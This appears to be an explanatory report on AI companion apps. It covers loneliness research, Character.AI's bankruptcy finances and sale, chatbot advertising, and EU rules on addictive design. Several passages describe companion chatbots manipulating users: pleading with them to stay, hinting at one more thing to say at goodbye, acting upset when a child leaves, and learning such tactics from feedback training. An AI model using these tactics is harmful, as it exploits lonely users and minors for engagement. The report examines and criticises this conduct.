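### Why heavy users are often lonelier

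Lonely people have more reason to talk to a companion, so heavy users could be lonelier than others even if companions reduce loneliness. Suppose each daily minute of use lowers loneliness by 0.01 points on a four-point scale over a month. A group that starts at 3.0 and talks for 40 minutes a day would end at 2.6, while a group that starts at 2.0 and talks for 5 minutes a day would end at 1.95. The heavy users would still be lonelier, although their loneliness would have fallen eight times as much.

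Fang and colleagues avoided this mistake by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but they could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier at the end, and may also talk to the chatbot more. Loneliness and chatbot use can also increase each other, if a lonely person turns to a chatbot and then has less time for friends.

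*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, is similarly cautious. It describes dependence and lost human contact as documented for some groups of users, but finds that nobody has yet measured how much of either AI companions cause in the population as a whole.

Researchers could learn more about how heavy use affects people who already have the habit by paying a random group of them to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone apps. Such a trial would not show whether the company's design had created the habit.

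### What a trial of exploitation would need

Emotional exploitation means using a person's attachment, loneliness or guilt to gain time, money or data against that person's interest. To test for it, researchers would need to change only one feature of a real companion app, such as how it says goodbye or the reward model that selects its replies. They would also need to let people use the app as much as they liked, and measure both what the company gained and how the users fared.

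The existing experiments each do part of this. The goodbye experiments measured extra use but not later wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing, but their participants couldn't choose to talk more often. A trial that did both could have several outcomes:

| Use or spending | Users' wellbeing | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The feature makes the product better |
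| Rises | Does not change | The feature takes up time or money without a visible benefit |
| Rises | Falls | Exploitation is possible |
| Does not rise | Falls | The feature does harm without helping the business |

Even if use rose and wellbeing fell, the researchers would need to know why people kept using the app. A very funny companion might keep people up too late without exploiting their loneliness. It would help to ask people about guilt and attachment, and to ask them beforehand how much they wanted to use the app.

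The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a simple two-group trial needs roughly:

**people per group = 16 ÷ d²**

A trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, roughly what people gained from six weeks without Facebook. If a feature harmed one user in twenty by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be only 0.025, and a trial would need about 26,000 people in each group to detect it. Kirk and colleagues' trial could have missed such a harm, because its margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 in either direction.

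Researchers could use fewer participants if they recruited only people who were already lonely or strongly attached. Giving such people a feature designed to exploit them would be hard to justify, but removing one would be much easier to justify. If a company's companion already pleads with users to stay, the company could replace the plea with a plain goodbye for half of them for six months, then compare how the two groups were doing.

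## Which companion businesses survive: costs, subscriptions and advertising, 2025 to 2026

Until October 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess whether companion apps made money. That month Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Under this US procedure, a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to set out the company's finances under oath. Active users spent an average of two hours a day on Character.AI, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

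### Character.AI's income and costs

Subscriptions and adverts brought in nearly all the revenue. Rijo, citing the declaration, reports that subscriptions grew from about $0.6 million a month in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Adams attributed the growth partly to more marketing. The company introduced adverts in mid-2025, and a year later they earned almost as much as subscriptions. At $9.99 a month each, $2.8 million a month would mean about 280,000 subscribers, or just over 2% of the app's 12 million monthly users.

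The technology site 404 Media published many of the cost figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays. Computing was the largest item:

| Per month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs | $13.8m | $10m | $7m (January to August) |
| Subscription revenue | $0.6m (January) | Not reported | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising revenue | None | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |

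Pay and benefits cost another $2.5 million a month in 2026. Rijo puts computing at 45% of all costs. If that share covers the same eight months, everything else, including lawyers and marketing, cost roughly $6 million a month.

Adams was asking a court to approve a quick sale, so he had some reason to stress how bad things were. But he swore to these figures, which makes them better evidence than the earlier estimates. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, from a firm that sells research on private companies, put annual recurring revenue at $30 million. The newsletter article *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* gives the company's own 2025 projection of $50 million. Revenue for August 2026, multiplied by twelve, comes to about $64 million. The estimates were therefore not far off on revenue, though revenue was the less important part of the company's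 finances.

### Two hours a day for a few cents

The declaration allows a rough estimate of revenue per hour of companionship. If a third of monthly users opened the app on a given day, about the share the company's 2025 figures imply, and each spent two hours on it, total use would be 240 million hours a month. Revenue would then be about 2.2 cents an hour, about half of it from adverts, and computing costs about 2.9 cents an hour.

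Facebook was earning up to 14 cents an hour from adverts in 2017, so it made as much from a user in less than twenty minutes as Character.AI made in two hours. It also didn't have to generate replies. If more people used Character.AI each day, its earnings and computing costs per hour would both be lower, but the computing would still cost more than the app earned.

On these numbers, serving a free user for an extra hour cost more than the adverts brought in, unless that hour was much cheaper than average. It may have been somewhat cheaper, because part of the computing bill presumably paid for training. In the invented example at the start of the report, by contrast, each advert-supported message made a profit.

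One reason Character.AI wanted so much engagement is that it could hope to earn more from each hour later. Another is that investors pay for engagement directly. Andreessen Horowitz advertised the two-hour average when it led a $150 million investment in 2023 that valued the company at $1 billion. A start-up can lose money on every conversation and still gain from longer ones if they attract investment.

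The average also covers only the people who stayed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, found a footnote giving a total of about 163 million current and past users. Some people may have had several accounts, but most people who tried the app had evidently left.

### Cheaper replies and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI had been cutting costs for some time. After its founders left, it stopped developing its own models and adapted freely available ones from Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others. It also moved to cheaper computer chips. According to Sacra, a change in January 2026 halved the cost of each token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes.

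These measures worked financially. Computing cost half as much in 2026 as in 2024, and revenue grew several times over. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, criticises them as "enshittification", the deliberate worsening of a product to make more money from it. Some users may well have found the cheaper models duller and the adverts annoying, but the company's losses were shrinking when it filed for bankruptcy.

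In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Sacra reports that it first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until the full ban began on November 25. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that state attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had said they were under 18. Estimates put monthly users at around 20 million in 2025, compared with 12 million in the declaration, and the ban probably explains part of the fall.

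Revenue kept rising after the ban. Teenagers are less likely to have a credit card, so the ban may have removed more cost than income. This is uncertain because the company was also spending more on marketing and showing more adverts. But at least one companion company excluded a large group of devoted users without its revenue collapsing, which weakens any argument that such companies can't afford to protect minors.

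### What the lawsuits cost

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for its difficulties. Families had sued over the deaths and self-harm of young users, and several states had taken action. The public accounts of the declaration give no total for legal costs. But computing and pay alone averaged about $9.5 million a month in 2026, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so Character.AI would have lost about $4 million a month even without the lawsuits. Koebler reports that the company conceded this in its filings.

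The lawsuits did more damage by deterring investors and buyers. Character.AI's loss of $4 million a month would be small for an AI company with willing investors, but it had spent more than a year looking for some. Its bank approached about 28 possible buyers and partners. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that they admired the product and its engaged users but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great. The search produced one proposal, which the company judged unworkable. The company also lost employees who doubted that it would last.

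Potential liability therefore damaged investors' confidence, in addition to the expense of lawyers and settlements. Insurers paid part of the settlements, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, found their repayments listed among the company's regular receipts. The company still had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed, enough for about seven more months of losses.

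Companion companies can no longer ignore the risk of lawsuits when they raise money. That risk is an imperfect measure of harm, because investors will avoid a company facing many lawsuits whether or not the claims are sound, and a company can do harm for years before anybody sues.

### The sale

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.ai's technology and hired most of the staff, but did not want the app. In November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, offered $10 million for what was left: the characters, the models, the brand and the users' accounts. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists users' conversations, advertising data and the accounts that earn money from adverts among the assets.

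The same bidder won the December auction with an offer of over $32 million, according to the company's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash and that the deal covers 21 million accounts. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the owner as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

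The price is about $1.50 per account, or six months' revenue at the August rate. The company insists that it is not selling data to a data buyer, and that chats will move with the app so people can continue them. Under-18s' accounts and data will not move. Keeping the chat history is a real benefit to attached users, but it is also part of what the buyer is paying for, since people are more likely to stay if leaving means losing years of conversation.

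The new owner doesn't have to recover the old development costs, and buyers in this kind of sale usually take the assets free of most earlier claims. It might therefore make money from a business that failed under the previous owner. But if use and prices stay as they were, computing will still cost more than the app earns. The owner can reduce the cost of replies, show more adverts, persuade more people to pay or restrict free use. Of these, only restricting free use gives users a reason to spend less time on the app.

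### The businesses that remain

Character.AI failed even though people were still interested in companions. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier.

Chai claims $100 million a year in recurring revenue, about 50% more than Character.AI was earning at the end. It built its business around low costs, and its 2024 experiment with mixing three small models was partly an attempt to get more engagement from less computing. According to Sacra's *CHAI's Inference Infrastructure Advantage*, Chai now runs hundreds of its own models on thousands of chips, using its own software. That could explain how it survives on users who resemble Character.AI's, but Chai has published no profit figure and may still be losing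 money. Sacra also reports that a storytelling app from the Korean company Wrtn reached $7.2 million a month in August 2026.

| Business | Latest figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | $5.3m in August 2026 | Sworn declaration |
| Chai | $100m a year | The company's claim |
| Wrtn's storytelling app | $7.2m in August 2026 | Sacra, a research vendor |
| Replika | 500,000 paying users in 2024 | Press report |
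| ChatGPT's adverts | $1bn a year | The company's claim |

Replika's revenue is uncertain. If each of those 500,000 people paid $5 a month, a modest price assumed for illustration, Replika would earn $30 million a year. It relies more on long relationships with paying users than on a large free audience, so it has fewer conversations to subsidise but depends more on people not wanting to leave.

The largest companies don't need companionship to pay for itself. Companion use is a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. Meta can fund its assistant and characters with advertising on its other products. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its chatbot Grok in July 2025, at first for subscribers, so they help sell a subscription that includes other features. Meta and xAI do not seem to report what these features earn. Unlike a small competitor, a large company can offer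 companions at a loss for years if they lead people to use its other products more.

### Adverts enter the conversation

General assistants began carrying adverts, or feeding them, at about the time Character.AI was discovering how little its own adverts earned.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI products to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, starting on December 16. Somebody who talks to the assistant about hiking might see adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or politics for this purpose. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. The change did not apply at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

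This creates a different incentive from showing banner adverts beside a chat. Meta can earn more from a short conversation in which a user mentions that they are about to move house than from two hours of fantasy roleplay. A companion that gets people to talk about themselves would suit Meta particularly well, even if they do not stay long, because the conversation helps it sell adverts on other pages.

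OpenAI announced its advertising plan in January 2026 and began testing adverts in the United States the next month, with users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It labelled the adverts and put them below answers. It promised to keep answers separate from adverts and conversations private, and said it would not show adverts near sensitive subjects such as mental health or to users it believed were under 18. It also said it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. That promise matters most for companion use, though it doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI does track.

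The known results are mostly financial. Advertising income of $1 billion a year would be $2 for each of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. Character.AI's August rate works out at $2.50 per monthly user. Facebook made about $37 a year from each daily user in late 2017. The comparison is loose because these figures count users differently and ChatGPT does not show adverts to everybody. Still, it suggests that chatbot companies could raise their advertising income a lot, and they will probably try.

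OpenAI can earn more per user without more conversation by matching adverts better, which wins advertisers more clicks and sales. But if better matching stops helping much, the obvious next step for companies is to try to increase the time people spend in the product. OpenAI could show that this isn't happening by publishing how use changes among people who see adverts and a comparable group who don't.

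Anthropic took the opposite course in February 2026 and promised to keep Claude free of adverts. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often, even though a helpful conversation may be short. The pledge is easy to check because users would notice an advert. Anthropic also gives up less revenue than a companion app would, because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. It still has an incentive to get those subscribers to renew. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing the policy and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

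### When replies become cheap

A company that charges users a flat fee still pays for each reply, so it has one reason to prefer moderate use. That reason weakens as inference costs fall.

The lifetime-value example from the first section, with a $10 subscription, 1,000 messages a month and 10% churn, shows how quickly. The table gives the monthly cancellation rate below which tripling the messages pays:

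| Cost of a message | Tripling use pays if cancellations fall below |
|---|---|
| $0.001 | 7.8% |
| $0.0005 | 8.9% |
| $0.0001 | 9.8% |

To cover its cost, the extra conversation has to keep more than one in five of the users who would have cancelled if that cost is at its highest, but only about one in fifty if it is at its lowest. A company with the lowest cost has almost no financial reason to discourage a user from talking all night, and a small one to encourage it.

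Cheap replies could also help users. Character.AI needed adverts partly because subscriptions could not cover the cost of serving free users. A company that can serve them for almost nothing has less need to make money from them, and could keep a basic companion free while relying on subscriptions for income. But nothing obliges a company to pass the savings on. It may spend them on voice, pictures and longer memory, which make a companion more appealing and harder to give up. And if adverts bring in 1 cent an hour, a fall in costs from 3 cents an hour to half a cent turns every extra hour with a free user from a loss into a profit.

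### Does competition protect users?

The hopeful argument is that users will leave a companion that exploits them. They have many alternatives, and leaving doesn't cut them off from their friends as leaving Instagram might. In De Freitas's experiments, a chatbot that refused to let people leave made them much more inclined to quit. Anthropic evidently expects some customers to prefer a chatbot without adverts, and in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' model of AI search, competition reduces advertising.

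For this to work, people have to notice what is happening and be able to leave. De Freitas found that people stayed longest, without being put off the app, when a companion hinted that it had one more thing to say. Attached users also can't easily take a companion to another app. They might copy the chat history, but many would feel that the character was no longer the same, as Replika's users did when an update changed their companions.

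*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) shows how competition could push companies to make their products more addictive. In their model, a company that earns money from users' attention can make its product more addictive, which lowers the overall benefit of using it but raises the value of each additional minute once people have started. They then spend more of their limited time on it and less on its rivals.

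An example with invented numbers shows the logic. A person has three hours in the evening to divide among companion apps. An app can be mild (d = 0) or addictive (d = 1):

**value of an app to the user = 2.2 − 1.5d + (1 + d) × ln(hours)**

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra hour worth less than the one before. The user chooses the division that gives the highest total value:

| Apps available | Hours on each | Total value to the user |
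|---|---|---|
| One mild app | 3 | 3.3 |
| One addictive app | 3 | 2.9 |
| Two mild apps | 1.5 and 1.5 | 5.2 |
| One addictive, one mild | 2 and 1 | 4.3 |
| Two addictive apps | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3.0 |

A company with no rival gets all three hours whatever it does, so it has no reason to make its app addictive. When two companies compete, the first to make its app addictive takes half an hour from the other, which then does the same to win it back. Both end up with the hours they started with. The user is worse off than with a single mild app, though still slightly better off than if they deleted one of the two.

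Ichihashi and Kim find that limits on use can help, because they leave companies less of users' time to compete for. In the example, a cap of an hour and a half per app would remove a company's gain from making its app addictive. They also find that a company that can charge for its product may make it less addictive, since people will pay more for a product they value more. This is a better argument for subscriptions than the claim that paying customers can cancel, but it still assumes that people judge a product's value correctly when they pay.

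The model's main assumption, that time is scarce and fixed, only partly fits companions. A lonely person may have hours to spare in the evening, and a company with no competitors could still take time from sleep or friends. The model also leaves out attachment that grows over months. Including it could change the model's results in either direction, because companies might compete for new users with generous free companions and then exploit those who are too attached to leave.

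Nobody seems to have tested either argument on companion apps. Competition will probably do most to reduce the things users notice and dislike, such as high prices, intrusive adverts and messages that guilt-trip them when they try to leave. It is less likely to stop apps from ending each reply with something intriguing, because users might spend less time on an app that stopped and more on its competitors.

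## European and Chinese rules on addictive design and AI companions, 2022 to 2026

Competition probably won't stop companies from using tactics that users don't notice, so preventing them depends largely on regulators. The European Union has spent more than two years investigating the design of social media feeds, and in autumn 2026 it proposed rules that would apply similar ideas to companion AI. China already has rules in force for AI that behaves like a person.

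### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Those decisions could include whether to keep watching, as well as the purchases and cancellations in the FTC's cases. But Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by the EU's older laws on unfair commercial practices or data protection, which excludes many of the most familiar dark patterns.

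Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" that their design creates and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA does not define addiction, but its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, mention interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour. Article 34 covers "serious negative consequences" for a person's physical and mental wellbeing, but for minors and public health it covers any actual or foreseeable negative effect. The "serious" standard would be hard to meet with average effects as small as those in the Facebook experiments. The Commission has an easier case if it can show harm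 to minors, which may be one reason minors appear so often in its findings.

### From TikTok's rewards to its feed

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened a case within weeks, alleging that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, and TikTok suspended the rewards. In August 2024, the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently binding. It never ruled on whether the rewards were unlawful.

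TikTok could give up the rewards without changing its main product, but the next case was about that product. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on February 6, concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission thinks these features put users into "autopilot mode" and that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Time spent at night is a better sign of harm than total time because it probably comes at the expense of sleep.

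The Commission also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports this concern, since limits that were hard to override reduced use. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll after a time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The largest possible fine would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

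The European Commission's later findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 6, 2026), look more closely at how the feed works. They concern "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows more and more videos on one subject, such as sadness or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials said that the case was "addressing a business model" and that no regulator had directly challenged engagement-based recommendations before. They had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials argue that seeing hundreds of these videos in a row is harmful, even if any one of them might be harmless.

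*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission's demands include giving more weight to what users explicitly say they want and no longer relying on viewing time. TikTok calls these findings inaccurate too. The change would directly target the kind of signal that YouTube adopted in 2012. It would be less useful for a chatbot, because users can give flattering replies high ratings.

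### Meta, X and the status of the cases

The European Commission made similar allegations against Meta on July 10, 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make recommendations depend less on engagement. In its view, users can easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta turns on automatically for teenagers, and parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill.

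These findings are preliminary and set out the breaches that the Commission suspects on the evidence so far. Before adopting a non-compliance decision, the Commission must let the company inspect the file and reply in writing, and must consult a board of national regulators. The decision may carry a fine, and the company can challenge it in court. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding commitments, as it did with TikTok Lite.

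| Case | Latest formal step | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Closed without a finding of breach |
| TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | No final decision |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | No final decision |
| Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | No final decision |
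| X's checkmarks, adverts and data access | €120 million fine, December 2025 | X is challenging it in court |

X received the first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to scams, its public archive of adverts was inadequate, and it failed to give researchers proper access to data. The checkmarks were deceptive design, but they misled users about who was behind an account and had little to do with how long people stayed on X.

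X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge. So the DSA has produced one disputed fine for deceptive design and no final decision on addictive design.

### Is the law clear enough?

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that courts may overturn the addictive-design findings. An authority may punish a company only under a rule that made clear what the company had to do. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act mention neither infinite scroll nor autoplay, and a duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" does not clearly require a company to switch off autoplay. The Commission could have published guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors, but it went straight to individual cases.

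This is a serious objection to a fine, though it may overstate how little warning the companies had. The recitals refer to addictive behaviour, and Article 35 lists changes to design and recommendations among the possible measures. A court could agree that the companies had to assess the risk and still reject the particular remedy. The allegation that TikTok and Meta ignored evidence of night-time use therefore looks more likely to hold up in court than the demand to disable autoplay.

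The same article suggests that preliminary findings are useful mainly as leverage in negotiations. The Commission fined X about 17 months after issuing its preliminary findings. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, Meta's in December 2027 and TikTok's feed in April 2028, with years of appeals to follow. A company might prefer to offer a redesign, which would give the public a quicker change but no ruling on what the law requires of other companies.

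### What reaches companions already

The DSA's rules for online platforms cover services that store what users provide and make it available to the public. A private conversation on Replika does not fit that description well, while Character.AI's public catalogue of user-made characters might. The rules apply more readily to a chatbot built into a large social network. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the Commission's investigation into X after its users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 of children. The investigation concerns what Grok produced, not whether people became attached to it.

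Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. They thought the DSA, data protection law and the AI Act might each apply in some cases.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, seems the most promising of the three at first. Since February 2025, it has banned two practices that resemble emotional exploitation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each ban has several conditions, and all of them must be met:

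| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Materially distorts the person's behaviour |
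| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

In De Freitas's experiment, a companion responded to a goodbye by hinting that it had one more thing to say, and people stayed an extra 82 seconds. The technique was arguably manipulative, but a delay of that length is not a significant harm. The AI Act's recitals allow for harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could point to months of such conversations. It would then have to show that the hints caused the damage, rather than the user's loneliness or enjoyment of the conversation. No existing trial has measured how much the hints contribute to such harm.

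The second ban does not require proof of manipulation, but its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. A regulator could argue that an isolated person is in a "specific social situation", but the recitals give extreme poverty and membership of a minority as examples, which suggests that the lawmakers were not thinking of loneliness. Children are clearly covered because of their age.

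Both bans cover a system's effect as well as its objective, so a regulator has less need to prove intent than the word "purposefully" suggests. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a model can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without its developers planning it. A company that trains on users' approval therefore could not defend itself simply by showing that nobody had asked for the behaviour, though the regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

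The AI Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. This protects people from deception but probably does little about attachment. Replika's users knew they were talking to software, and many still grieved when it changed.

Goutbeek (2026), a researcher at the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, concluded in April that existing EU law was insufficient for AI companions and proposed additions to the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act.

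### Why Italy fined Replika's maker

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used older law to impose the best-known European penalty on a companion AI company. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. It fined the company €5 million in April 2025 and announced the fine in May.

The Garante found that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its uses of personal data and had given users an inadequate privacy notice. Luka also had no effective way to check ages, although it claimed to exclude minors, and the age checks it added later were still deficient. These failings breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The Garante did not find that Replika had made anyone dependent, or that charging for romance was unlawful.

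If the previous section's rough estimate of $30 million a year is right, the fine came to about ten weeks of Replika's revenue, which would hurt a small company. But Luka could comply fully, with a proper legal basis, a clear notice and strict age checks, and still train its companion to make adults more attached. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model, but that too is about the handling of personal data.

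Data protection law can nevertheless affect the business model indirectly. Companion apps collect information about users' health, sex lives and beliefs, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. A company that cannot lawfully reuse these conversations has less material for training and advertising, so it gains less from encouraging users to confide.

### The KIDS Act and emotional dependence

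On September 17, 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the act mainly as a way to stop children under 15 from opening social media accounts by themselves, but the act also contains the EU's first rules written for AI companions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still amend or reject it.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, goes through Article 14, which covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to:

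- avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it;
- assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring.

Social networks and games could not turn on a built-in AI companion automatically, display it prominently, or encourage minors to use it.

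Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. A company that never checked ages would therefore have to treat every user as a possible minor, so not checking, which may have helped Luka, would become a disadvantage.

Including general chatbots seems sensible, because a rule limited to apps sold as friends would miss many of the conversations in which children confide in AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children and teenagers. In that survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents estimated 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it.

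The term "emotional dependencies" in Article 14 is difficult to interpret. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, but the text is narrower than that. A teenager could still talk to a warm and sympathetic chatbot, and the provider would have to work out when comfort was likely to turn into dependence. Roeingh's examples of unclear cases include a companion that acts upset when a child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable.

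Providers could test for those behaviours with simulated users, as in the audits of companion apps. Predicting dependence is harder. Kirk and colleagues needed a month and thousands of adults to study it, and few ethics committees would let a company run such a study on ten-year-olds before a launch. Monitoring after release is therefore important. Unfortunately, small companies would be exempt, even though a companion app with very few staff can reach a lot of children.

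The rule on memory is clearer but has drawbacks. A companion that remembers earlier conversations feels more like a friend, but it can also detect that a child who mentioned suicide yesterday may still be in danger, which is why the proposal has a safety exception. To use that exception, a provider would presumably have to keep records of conversations that it is otherwise barred from using. Limiting memory also would not stop every tactic, since hinting that there was one more thing to say worked on people who had used the chatbot for only five minutes.

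Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the relational behaviour that the article is meant to limit. According to Martin, the KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and officials said this rule came directly from the TikTok investigation. There seems to be no equivalent rule for chatbots trained on data about which replies keep children writing.

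A provider would still be responsible for what the trained chatbot does, and regulating outcomes can cover practices that a rule on training would miss. A rule against engagement labels, for example, would have covered Chai's method, but not a company that ran A/B tests and kept whichever version brought children back. But outcomes take time to appear and are easy to dispute, whereas a reward model's training data is a matter of record. Chatbots would be supervised under the AI Act's system, and the existing investigative powers would extend to the new duties. If regulators use those powers to request reward signals and test results, they could partly make up for the lack of a separate rule on training.

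*Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, supports covering companions and general chatbots together. It asks for clearly defined protections and independent verification. Without independent verification, a company would largely judge for itself whether its product makes children dependent.

### The Digital Fairness Act

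The proposed KIDS Act would not protect adults, who pay for most companion subscriptions. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would cover them but is also not yet law.

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit businesses from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to the DSA's ban, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its size or business model. It would cover Replika and Chai. The Act would also list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law.

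A cancellation page is clearly part of an interface, but it is less certain that a companion's own words would count. If a companion tells a subscriber that it will suffer without them, the company might argue that this is conversation. But the company chose or trained the chatbot that wrote the message, and the message may well influence whether the person pays for another month. The reference to economic behaviour strengthens the case for covering such messages because it connects the attachment to a decision about money, though it would help less with a free user who only loses sleep.

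Existing law defines vulnerable consumers by infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal also refers to a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, and perhaps severe isolation, but courts would have to decide how grave a misfortune must be.

Several other provisions concern the ways companion apps earn money:

- Sellers would have to show the real-money value of items priced in a virtual currency, and such currencies would be off by default for minors in products aimed at them or known to be used by them.
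- Advertisers could not use profiling to target people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, nor use sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation for it.
- The ban on profiling-based prices likely to cause harm would cover consumers whom the seller knows to be vulnerable.

A company would not have to collect more data to check whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable, so it could avoid some of these rules by not finding out. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerability, but the article on advertising does not include it.

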